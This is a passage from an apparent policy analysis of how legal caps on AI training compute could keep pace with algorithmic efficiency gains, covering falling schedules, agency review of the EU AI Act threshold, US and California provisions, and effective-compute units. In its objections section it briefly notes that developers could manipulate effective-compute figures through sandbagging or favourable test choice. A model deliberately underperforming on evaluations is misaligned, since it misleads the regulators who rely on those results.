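Suppose the schedule uses a rate of s and the true efficiency factor is g. After t years, a developer at the cap can train a model that would have taken this much compute with first-day methods:

C0 × (g / s)^t

If the cap falls by a factor of s = 3 each year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g = 6, the cap is (6/3)^3 = 8 times too loose after three years and 32 times too loose after five. If the cap started at 10^24 FLOP, a run at the cap after three years would match a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP with today's methods, just short of the EU's trigger. If g is 16, the median in Scher's analysis, the cap is about 150 times too loose after three years. A run at the cap would then match one of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, which is above the threshold in the California and New York laws.

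Even a schedule that lowers the cap much too slowly removes most of the growth in the effective compute the cap allows. With a g of 6, a run at a cap fixed at 10^24 would after three years match a run 216 times that size using the original algorithms. Under the schedule, the multiple would be 8. The schedule also delays the point at which the cap is ten times too loose, from 15 months to more than three years at a g of 6, and from about ten months to about 16 months at a g of 16.

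To keep a cap within a factor of ten of the right level, lawmakers would have to know g to within a factor of 2.2 for a three-year schedule and 1.26 for a ten-year schedule. Central estimates of g for language models range from about 2 to 60.

The schedule could also lower the cap too fast. If g is 2.1, as Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies, a schedule with a rate of 3 makes the cap about three times too low after three years and six times too low after five. Developers then can't train some models that lawmakers meant to allow.

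A cap that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, because governments can raise it and developers can then train the models they had to postpone. If a cap is too high and a developer trains a model that it should have prevented, lowering the cap does not undo the training. A government could order the developer to delete the model, but it would have to be sure that nobody had copied it, and anyone may have a copy if the developer has published the parameters. Others could also train new models on its outputs. In MIRI's view, there might not be time to give the order.

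But a cap that is too low also does lasting harm. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people will die during any unnecessary delay, and raising the cap afterwards will not help them. An overly strict cap may also lead countries to leave the agreement, which Miotti's draft would let them do on six months' notice. The argument for a low cap is therefore strongest for people who think a dangerous model could do far more harm than a delay would.

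A standard result in decision theory turns this judgement into a rate. Suppose the harm from an error is proportional to the number of factors of ten by which the cap is off, and a cap that is too loose does k times as much harm as one that is too strict by the same factor. Expected harm is then lowest at the rate that has a probability of k/(k + 1) of being above the true g. If loose errors do nine times as much harm, this is the rate that g has only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for g runs from 2 to 50, so the rate is about 50.

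A cap of 10^24 FLOP that falls by a factor of 50 each year reaches 2 × 10^22 after one year and 8 × 10^18 after three. A single H100 can perform 8 × 10^18 operations in a little over two hours. Because the rate of algorithmic progress, g, is so uncertain, a cautious schedule soon forbids almost all training of language models, including many that nobody considers dangerous.

A rate of 3 is hard to defend because the schedule has to offset catch-up progress, which most researchers who have measured it put well above 3. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind because many developers have already passed what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves when the schedule begins. Someone who sees danger only in models far beyond today's could accept a schedule that is too slow for a few years, but they would then be relying mostly on the starting cap.

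### A low fixed cap instead

Lawmakers could make the whole reduction on the first day. If they expect the regime to last T years, they would set the cap at:

C = C0 / g^T

With a C0 of 10^24, a g of 3 and a T of five years, the fixed cap would be 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP from the start. The falling cap reaches that level in year five, so the fixed cap is stricter until then and looser afterwards.

The fixed cap works better when the estimate of g is wrong. The table compares the two caps when lawmakers assume g is 3 but it is actually 6 or 16. Each number is the level a run at the cap can reach divided by the intended level, so 1 is exactly right and anything above 1 is too loose.

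| Years | Falling cap, g = 6 | Fixed cap, g = 6 | Falling cap, g = 16 | Fixed cap, g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 5.3 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9 | 152 | 17 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 4,300 | 4,300 |

The falling cap is too loose almost from the beginning. The fixed cap stays below the intended level for about three years if g is 6 and about two years if g is 16. By the fifth year the two caps are equally loose, because both are the same number of FLOP and the error in g has had the same time to build up.

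However, the fixed cap would immediately forbid every run between 4.1 × 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, even though the lawmakers consider these runs acceptable with today's methods. Regulators would also have to monitor much smaller runs from the first day, whereas the falling cap would delay this for several years.

A fixed cap also requires lawmakers to guess how long the regime will last. If they plan for ten years and g is still 3, the cap has to be set at 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP from the start. Planning for Yudkowsky's 30 years would lower it to 5 billion FLOP.

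A margin lasts ln(margin) / ln(g) years. If the cap is 1,000 times lower than the level lawmakers want to keep out of reach, it holds for 6.3 years at a g of 3, 3.9 years at 6 and 1.7 years at 60. Lowering g to 1.5 would extend that to 17 years, which is why MIRI combines its fixed cap with limits on algorithm research.

Lawmakers could also combine a smaller margin with a schedule, for example by setting the cap ten times below the level they consider safe and lowering it by a factor of 3 each year. If g is 6, the margin lasts a little over three years, and if g is 16, about 17 months. This approach forbids less on the first day than the low fixed cap, and it leaves more time to notice that the rate is wrong than a schedule without a margin.

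### Sudden jumps in efficiency

The formula assumes steady progress, but a single discovery can bring several years' worth at once. The move to reasoning models may have brought a tenfold gain on some benchmarks, while a cap that falls threefold each year takes about two years to fall tenfold.

After a tenfold jump in efficiency, the cap stays ten times too loose even if efficiency then grows at exactly the scheduled rate. To close the gap, the cap has to fall faster than efficiency grows. If g is 3, raising the scheduled rate from 3 to 4 would close the gap in eight years, and raising it to 6 would close it in a little over three. Lawmakers could instead make one extra tenfold cut, but they would first have to learn of the discovery, and the company that made it would have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Meanwhile, under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the company could legally train a model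 that would have taken 10^25 FLOP without the discovery.

Efficiency growth could also rise and stay higher. Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He is describing AI progress in general, and some of it may come from additional chips, which would not require the cap to fall faster. But if g rose from 3 to 6 per year under a schedule with a rate of 3, the cap would be four times too loose two years later. If g rose to 16, the cap would be 28 times too loose.

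The size of the largest possible jump is unknown, but the human brain offers a very rough comparison. The forum post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts the compute a brain uses in 30 years of learning at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Researchers disagree about how to express the brain's activity in FLOP, and a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so the figure may leave out much of what made the learning possible. If the estimate is about right, a training method as efficient as a human brain could reach much of human ability under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A schedule that divides that cap by 3 each year would take about two years to bring it down to 10^23 FLOP, the bottom of the range. To leave enough margin for such a discovery, the cap would have to start below 10^23 FLOP.

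### Models trained before the cap

A schedule limits new training runs, but developers can go on improving models they trained before the law took effect. How much they can improve them depends on how the law counts further training.

If each new run counts separately, older models can keep improving even as the cap falls. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, for example, a developer could post-train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with up to 10^23 FLOP, about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Erben and colleagues cite a fine-tuning experiment in which a similar share of compute produced a large gain in school mathematics. Even if the post-training limit also fell on schedule, a developer could improve the same model further each year, and the gains would add up.

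Alternatively, the law could count all the compute that has ever gone into a model. Any further training of a model already above the cap would then be illegal. This would be hard to enforce for gpt-oss-120B and other models whose parameters anyone can download. Sixteen H100s, probably too few for regulators to monitor reliably, could perform 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

Miotti's draft goes further by having countries prohibit the possession and use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as their development. At a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the ban would cover gpt-oss-120B, and governments would have to find copies on private computers.

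A ban on possession also works badly with a falling threshold. Suppose a developer lawfully trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year, when the threshold is 10^24. If the threshold falls by a factor of 3 to 3.3 × 10^23 a year later, the model becomes illegal to own. Yet a new model trained at the lower threshold with the latest methods would be legal, even though it would match a run of 10^24 FLOP with first-year methods, about twice the older model's compute. Miotti's draft has no exception for older models. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by judging each model against the threshold in force when it was trained. They would then need a separate rule for later improvements, since better prompting or a little more training can make an old model more capable without changing its original compute.

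## Limits that an agency resets

Lawmakers who doubt that they can predict g can write a starting limit into the law and let an agency change it. The agency could respond to a sudden discovery or to evidence that algorithms are improving faster than expected, but it could also do nothing. So far, laws and bills have mostly dealt with changes to compute triggers, and these provisions are the best available evidence of how an adjustable cap might fare.

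### Who may change the number

In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* calls this a statutory duty. Article 51(3) sets no date for a change and does not specify whether the thresholds should rise or fall.

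The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of an EU law without new legislation. Under Article 97, it first consults experts from the member states. After adopting the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The act takes effect if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that where a law gives no deadline, the Commission decides when to adopt such measures. So although the Commission has to keep the threshold current, it also judges when the threshold is out of date.

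Heim and Koessler think the Act implies that the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. The Act's stricter duties are for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which they take to mean the most advanced at any given time. They argue that legislators would have specified a date if they had meant the best models at one particular moment.

In the United States, section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis", in consultation with three other departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set a threshold of 10^26 operations that applied until the Secretary replaced it. That threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He could do this without Congress because the Secretary's power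 came from an executive order.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, had a more detailed update clause. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the bill's initial thresholds of 10^26 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset both figures every year, considering how much compute had gone into models likely to cause severe harm, the thresholds in federal law, and the views of industry and academics. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force.

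California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives the agency less power. Each year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still covers models at the frontier, and the legislature then decides. New York's RAISE Act also writes its threshold into the statute, so it stays the same until the legislature amends it or lets an agency do so.

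| Instrument | Who decides | Grounds | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | State of the art | "When necessary" |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | None given | "Regular basis" |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Harmful models, federal thresholds, outside views | Yearly from 2027 |
| SB 53 | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Technical developments, research, standards | Yearly advice from 2027 |

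None of these four instruments requires the limit to fall as algorithms improve. In all four, the limit stays the same if the responsible body does nothing.

### The review of the EU's threshold

No agency is known to have changed a compute limit under any of these powers. The Commission has come closest. On 20 January 2025, the French government asked it to update the threshold before duties for model providers began on 2 August that year, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), an article for the regulatory news service MLex. The request was part of a list of proposals for simplifying EU rules.

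DeepSeek's models then drew worldwide attention because the company reported training them cheaply. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities could be reached with less compute. The first point is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it. Regnier agreed that the threshold should change over time and wanted to add benchmarks and other indicators of ability.

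Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, by July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and letting companies contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

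The duties took effect in August 2025 with the threshold still at 10^25. Two months later, Erben and colleagues published their advice to raise it to 10^26. In November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that did not change the threshold. Euronews (2025) reported that the CCIA, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

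In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis, which drew on an internal note seen by MLex. The top priority was procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission had "de-prioritised" further criteria for identifying systemic risk, so it planned to review the threshold before the ability tests that Regnier wanted to add to it.

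Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold within months. He called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market, and of how far a regulator can adapt rules without making them unpredictable.

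The Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. Providers above the threshold could then face fines.

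In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep pace with AI by pointing to a scientific panel of 60 experts that advises the Commission, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported. Her staff were then reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety measures.

The threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 into late November. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, describe later deadlines and new prohibitions among the changes to the law, but no new compute threshold.

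France, Germany, the industry group and the Commission's outside experts all wanted a higher threshold. DeepSeek gave the Commission a reason to lower it, but nobody in these accounts campaigned for that. If the Commission had followed the advice it received, its first use of the power would have been to raise the threshold.

The delay mattered less than it would have under a cap, because a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as risky. These options may also have made changing the threshold less urgent.

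### Reasons to lower a limit and reasons to raise it

Whether the EU threshold became too strict or too loose depends on its purpose. Twenty-two months passed between the French request and late November 2026. If g was 3, a run of 10^25 FLOP at the end of that period could match a run of about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP that used the methods available at the start. If g was 6, it could match one of about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator that wanted to examine every model of a given ability was therefore missing more and more of them.

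The largest training runs also grew over the same period. Erben and colleagues estimate that they grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs would have become 13 to 19 times bigger in 22 months. The same threshold was therefore becoming too low for a regulator that wanted to examine only the most advanced models.

Heim and Koessler describe a related dilemma for regulators that want a limit to keep covering models with a fixed ability. They have to lower the limit as algorithms improve, but the lower limit then covers start-ups and universities, which may struggle to meet duties intended for large companies. Regulators also have more developers to supervise. Heim and Koessler see these effects as a possible reason to raise the limit.

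The burden could spread quickly if a regulator lowered a limit of 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 3 each year. At their 2024 prices, a run at the limit would cost about $260,000 after three years instead of $7 million, or less than $100,000 if chips kept getting cheaper at the rate they cite.

Cheaper chips are a better argument for raising the limit than better algorithms are. Cheaper chips bring more developers above even a fixed limit, whereas better algorithms burden small developers only if the regulator lowers the limit to keep pace with capability. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator that raises the limit accepts more risk, because the models it stops examining are as capable as before.

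To protect small developers, SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million, an amount the agency could not change. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but smaller runs would still have been exempt, even if algorithmic progress had made them as capable as larger ones. As chips became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted larger runs too.

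Erben and colleagues also favour following the frontier. They expect smaller runs to gain abilities that once required the largest ones, and they would deal with this mainly through other rules. They call lowering the threshold a "last resort", because it could capture many older models that no longer need scrutiny. A regulator could exempt models developed before a certain date, but that would complicate the law. Their advice suits the AI Act because the Commission can still designate a dangerous model below the threshold. A cap lacks this backup, since any run below it is legal unless another rule forbids it.

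### How fast a limit needs to fall

A regulator that wants the limit to track risk may not need to lower it as fast as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains determine only the fastest the limit would need to fall. Society can become better at dealing with a given ability, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. A dangerous model may therefore be less dangerous a few years later, even though it can do the same things.

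A small change to the formula for a falling cap expresses this argument:

C(t) = C0 × (a / g)^t

Here *a* is the factor by which the safe level of ability, measured in compute with first-day methods, rises each year. If society does not adapt, *a* is 1 and the limit falls by the full factor *g* each year. If *g* is 3 and *a* is 1.5, the limit halves each year. If both are 3, the limit does not change. Nobody has measured *a*, and it probably differs for each danger.

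The claim that g is an upper limit also holds only if a is never less than 1, which Heim and Koessler's reasoning doesn't guarantee. They note that malicious actors could become more numerous or more willing to use AI, and that AI could help attackers more than defenders. In either case, the same model would become more dangerous over time, and the limit would have to fall faster than efficiency grows. Their calculation also leaves out cheaper hardware, which may increase the total danger by letting more groups afford a dangerous model.

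The argument from adaptation is weaker for a cap than for a trigger. Under a trigger, companies and governments can study finished models and learn what to defend against. If a cap works, those models do not exist, so people have less opportunity to prepare for them. They can still make some preparations, such as improving computer security or stocking more medicine, but a regulator could not easily check whether these were enough.

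The argument from adaptation is stronger while developers at the cap are still catching up with older models. If those models stay in use, as under MIRI's proposed agreement, people can adapt to their abilities before developers reproduce them in smaller runs. That might justify lowering the cap at less than the catch-up rate. Once runs at the cap match the best earlier models, further progress would bring abilities that nobody has had a chance to prepare for.

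Adaptation also helps little against superintelligence, MIRI's main concern, because the first failure might be permanent. An agency responsible for a cap therefore has good reason to lower it at the full rate g unless it has evidence that society has adapted to the abilities in question. An agency responsible for a trigger can accept weaker evidence, because a model it wrongly leaves out can still come under the rules later.

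### What delay costs

If an agency takes d years to change a limit, the limit loosens by a factor of g^d in the meantime. The table gives this factor for several delays.

| Delay | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 18 months | 5.2 | 14.7 | 64 |
| 24 months | 9 | 36 | 256 |

Over an 18-month process, the limit loosens by a factor of about 5 if g is 3 and about 15 if g is 6. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a g of 6, by the end of the process a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is above the EU's trigger.

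The EU's legal procedure accounts for only a small part of its delay. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council normally have three to six months to object. At a g of 3, the limit would loosen by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in that time. The Commission went most of the 22 months after the French request without adopting an act, and a shorter procedure would not have changed that.

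The delay begins before an agency opens a review, because researchers need time to collect scores and compute estimates. If an agency relied on evidence that was a year old and then took six months to act, the new limit would be 18 months out of date when it took effect.

Regular reviews add to the delay unless the agency plans ahead. Suppose an agency reviews a cap once a year, bases it on the evidence available when the review begins, and takes six months to put it into force. Just before the next change takes effect, the evidence behind the current cap is 18 months old. If the agency instead reviews the cap twice a year and takes three months to put it into force, the evidence is at most nine months old, and the cap is at most 2.3 times too loose if g is 3 and 3.8 times if g is 6.

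An agency can reduce this error by setting each cap at the level it expects to be right at the end of the period. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment to the EU trigger, but in the other direction, with each six-month review allowing for two-fold growth in the largest training runs. An agency that changed a cap every 18 months could divide it by a further g^1.5 in advance. It would then have to predict g, as it would for a fixed schedule, but only for 18 months. If it assumed a g of 3 and the true value was 6, the cap would be 2.8 times too loose at the end of that period, compared with 32 times after five years on a fixed schedule.

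### Faster procedures and fixed review dates

One remedy is a faster procedure for urgent cases. US agencies can skip public notice and comment on a new rule if they show good cause, and some EU laws allow urgent delegated acts that apply at once and are repealed if Parliament or the Council objects. Article 97, as adopted in 2024, has no urgent procedure. Erben and colleagues suggest combining regular reviews with emergency changes for unexpected breakthroughs, and setting minimum periods between ordinary changes so that companies can plan.

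A fast procedure is especially useful for a cap because notice gives developers time to evade the change. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half its peak speed could complete a run of that size in about 23 days. If an agency announced a lower cap three months in advance, the owner could complete three such runs before it took effect. The agency could prevent this by applying the new cap to any run that starts after the announcement. For a trigger, by contrast, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators publish projected thresholds early, because training runs take two to six months and companies need to know which duties will apply.

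Speed matters less when an agency raises a cap than when it lowers one, because a cap that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too loose. Lawmakers could therefore let the agency lower a cap by a quick procedure and raise it only by a slower one. A lowered cap could likewise stay in force while courts consider a challenge.

None of these procedures helps if the agency does not want to start one. Fixed review dates are meant to solve that problem. Miotti's draft treaty has a yearly review, and Erben and colleagues suggest two a year. Heim and Koessler think an agency should check at least every couple of months, and more often if algorithms or chips start improving faster.

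Erben and colleagues see disadvantages in a fixed review calendar. Companies could time their training runs around the reviews or choose what to disclose beforehand, and a breakthrough might come just after a review. They tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent body, because its staff would become experts in how compute relates to ability. The threshold would be less predictable for companies, and the body would need enough money and skilled staff.

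However, scheduling a review does not set a deadline for a decision. The Commission listed a review among its 2026 priorities, but as far as public accounts show, it had not changed the threshold by the end of November. SB 53 sets a date for the Department of Technology's advice but not for the legislature's response. If lawmakers want a review schedule to have an effect, they have to specify what happens to the limit when nobody acts.

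### A limit that falls unless the agency acts

Lawmakers could write a schedule into the law that lowers the cap by a set factor each year, and let the agency suspend or change it. To stop the cap from falling, the agency would have to publish a decision with reasons. Heim and Koessler describe a more general version, in which a threshold moves automatically under a rule but regulators can still correct it.

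A default decline matters when the agency does nothing. Suppose a cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of 3 a year unless the agency acts, and the agency does nothing for 22 months, the length of time the EU threshold stayed unchanged after the French request. The cap falls to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is correct if g is 3. If g is 6, the cap is 3.6 times too loose, while a fixed cap would be 27 times too loose. If g is only 2.1, as Gundlach and colleagues' work implies, the cap is about 1.9 times too strict.

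The default also determines who has to persuade the agency. When a limit stays the same unless the agency acts, companies that benefit from a loose limit have little reason to reveal how much their algorithms have improved. If the limit falls by default, those companies have to show that efficiency has grown more slowly than the schedule assumes. They have the best data on that, but they may disclose only the results that help their case. The agency would need the power to demand all relevant compute records and test results, because otherwise it would be deciding on evidence the companies had selected.

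An agency under pressure might suspend the reduction repeatedly, so lawmakers could limit each suspension to six months. After that, the cap would drop to its scheduled level unless the agency gave new reasons. A single six-month suspension would leave the cap 1.7 times as high as scheduled at a g of 3, or 2.4 times as high at a g of 6. An agency could still keep the cap fixed by renewing the suspension every time, but it would have to defend each renewal in public.

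The main risk is that the cap keeps falling when nobody wants it to, which might happen if a government left the agency without staff or members of an international body failed to agree on a correction. After five years at a rate of 3, the cap would be low enough to forbid much ordinary research on language models. Lawmakers could set a floor, or have the reductions stop after a fixed number of years unless the legislature renewed them. A stop date would limit the harm from an overly strict cap, but after that date the cap would allow more capable models every year as algorithms improved.

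The rule also needs the right reference point. Heim and Koessler mention a trigger that stays at a tenth of the largest known training run, as do Erben and colleagues, who warn that leading companies could influence such a limit by choosing what to disclose, and that it would not account for better algorithms. If the rule set a cap instead of a trigger, it would also be circular, because no legal run could exceed the cap. Once the older, larger runs dropped out of the calculation, each update would cut the cap to a tenth of its previous level. If those runs stayed in, the cap would never fall.

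A trigger aimed at the most advanced models should by default rise in line with the largest training runs. If it fell, the regulator would spend its limited staff time on older and smaller models. A trigger meant to catch models with a fixed ability could fall by default, but it would cover a growing number of developers, and the agency would need the resources to supervise them.

A default protects only against an agency that fails to act. It would not have kept Executive Order 14110 in force, because President Trump revoked the whole order. A legislature can also repeal a schedule as easily as a fixed number. Companies might lobby harder against a cap that becomes stricter every year than against one that loosens without any decision. A treaty would be harder for a single government to change, though a country could still withdraw from one like Miotti's.

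## Caps counted in effective compute

A schedule and an agency both keep a limit current by changing the number in the law. Lawmakers could instead keep the number and change the unit, as governments do when they state a sum of money in the prices of a particular year. The unit would be effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year:

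E = C × A

C is the number of operations in the training run. A is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given performance has fallen since the base year. From here on, E means effective compute, not what it stood for in the scaling law quoted earlier. In the base year A is 1, so raw and effective compute are the same. If A has since risen to 8, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 8 × 10^24 base-year FLOP, because a developer using base-year methods would have needed that much for the same result.

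*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the idea to an inflation adjustment and gives the example of a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. As a cap, it would allow this much raw compute t years after 2023:

C(t) = 10^25 / A(t)

If efficiency has grown by a steady factor of g each year, A is g^t after t years. By 2026, A would be 27 if g is 3 and 216 if g is 6. The limit written in the law would still be 10^25 FLOP, but the largest run allowed would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in the first case and 4.6 × 10^22 in the second. With 1,000 H100s at full speed, a developer would reach the higher limit in a little over four days and the lower one in about 13 hours.

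### One index or one for each developer

If an agency publishes a single value of A for the whole field, the cap on physical compute falls at a measured rate instead of a predicted one. The two rates differ when progress is uneven. If A triples in one year and then, after a discovery, grows tenfold in the next, a schedule that assumes A triples every year divides the cap by 9, while the published index divides it by 30. The index corrects the schedule's error without a new law, but only after somebody has measured the jump and published the figure.

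Errors also affect the index differently. If researchers can compare the latest methods directly with base-year methods, the only error comes from that comparison and doesn't grow with time. Direct comparison gets harder each year, though, because nobody trains very large models with old methods and new models soon score close to the maximum on old tests. Statisticians would then have to compare each year's methods with the previous year's and multiply the results, which would also multiply the errors. If every yearly estimate of progress were too low by a factor of 1.3, the cap would be 3.7 times too loose after five years.

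A single index is an average, and some developers do better than average. Suppose that in 2026 the index is 27, one firm's methods have an A of 54, and another's have an A of 9. The table shows what a cap of 10^25 "2023 FLOP" means for each firm.

| | Firm's own A | Raw limit using its own A (FLOP) | Effective compute it can reach under the single index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient firm | 54 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^25 |
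| Less efficient firm | 9 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Under the single index, both firms may use 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The efficient firm can train a model at twice the intended level, while the other can reach only a third of that level. Actual gaps may be much larger, since Mertens and colleagues estimated a 60-fold difference in efficiency between Microsoft and small developers.

If each firm has its own A, both firms end up at the same effective compute, but the efficient firm's raw limit is one-sixth of the other's. A better algorithm still saves a firm money but no longer lets it train a more capable model. That weakens one motive for racing to improve algorithms, but it also gives every firm a reason to understate its A. A firm could register an old method, obtain a generous limit, and switch to a better method partway through the run. To prevent this, the regulator would have to inspect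 training code and data, which firms guard closely.

Lawmakers could also assign every developer the A of the most efficient one. In the example, both firms would have a limit of 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and neither could exceed the intended level. This cautious choice suits a cap, but the agency would have to know how efficient the best secret methods are.

### Measuring the gain

To measure A, researchers would train several models of different sizes with base-year methods and draw a curve of performance against compute. The new model's effective compute is the compute at which this curve reaches the new model's performance. Dividing it by the new model's raw compute gives A. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs as well as a base-year model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its A is 8.

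When researchers measure a finished model this way, they get E directly from its performance. The raw compute C affects only how they split E into two factors. A cap on E is therefore a limit on test results, expressed in FLOP, and the developer can't be sure of complying until the model exists.

A developer could estimate its A beforehand from small trial runs, but a method's gain can depend on scale. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, small-model trials would have understated a modern Transformer's gain almost fourfold.

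A cap counted in effective compute depends on the measure of performance, which researchers call the anchor. Heim and Koessler place possible anchors on a spectrum from technical measures, such as loss, to tests of what a model can do. In their view, effective compute can track risk only as well as its anchor does.

Validation loss gives a good curve, but it predicts particular abilities only loosely. Heim and Koessler note that such an anchor makes effective compute similar to training compute as a measure of risk, but hides the similarity. Values of A calculated from loss are also sensitive to error. Suppose that with base-year methods the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−0.1). Cutting that part by 10 per cent then takes (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9, times as much compute, so a new method that achieves the same cut with no extra compute has an A of 2.9. A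 5 per cent error in that part of the loss changes A by a factor of about 1.7. Firms would also have to use the same test text, split into tokens in the same way, and the regulator would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it.

Benchmarks are closer to what lawmakers care about, but their scores can jump suddenly with scale, as GPT-3's did in arithmetic. Researchers then can't use the scores to tell a model just below the jump from one far below it. The amount of compute a cap allows also depends on the test. Given the gains Mertens and colleagues measured, a cap of 10^25 "early-2023 FLOP" would have allowed 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2024 if measured by their broad multiple-choice test, and 9 × 10^23 if measured by their mathematics problems.

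That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in converting scores to compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated g at about 4 from one Llama family and about 20 from another, which implies an A of 64 or 8,000 over three years. The same legal cap would allow 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP under the first estimate and 1.3 × 10^21 under the second.

Averaging efficiency gains over a basket of tests would reduce the effect of each test's quirks. Heim and Koessler think that a good measure of effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, perhaps with "a nominal basket of benchmarks". But an average can hide the ability that makes a model dangerous. If efficiency improves 3-fold on nine of ten equally weighted tests and 100-fold on the tenth, a test of virology skill, the geometric average is about 4.3. A cap lowered by that factor would be about 23 times too loose for virology.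 An agency could give dangerous skills more weight, but it would have to decide in advance which skills those are.

### Objections to using it in law

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute for the time being. Besides the problem of choosing an anchor, they point out that researchers have not agreed on when to test a model. Fine-tuning and better prompts both raise scores, so the same model can have several values of E, and someone would have to decide which kinds of prompt to allow.

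A developer could also manipulate its effective compute figure by choosing favourable tests or by sandbagging. Outsiders would need confidential information to check the figure, and regulators may lack the expertise. If firms had to publish their effective compute alongside their raw compute, rivals could work out how good their algorithms were, which might intensify competition. Heim and Koessler also worry that, because the measure combines compute with ability, people may mistake it for a complete measure of risk and do less to assess risks directly.

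*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises some of the same objections, mainly that there is no agreed way to define or calculate effective compute. It adds that effective compute alone would not reflect changes in risk, such as those from better protective measures. To account for those changes, a regulator would still have to change the number in the law.

Several of these objections apply mainly when each developer has its own A. A firm can't manipulate a field-wide index by making one model fail a test, and it knows its limit before it starts training. But researchers disagree about the index's value. Heim and Koessler could cite only four papers on algorithmic efficiency. Researchers have since published more, but their central estimates of g for language models run from about 2 to 60. A cap of 10^25 "2023 FLOP" would allow 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 if g is 2, but only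 4.6 × 10^19 if g is 60. A government that adopted the unit would have to set the index by law despite this disagreement, and firms would have billions of dollars at stake in the decision.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

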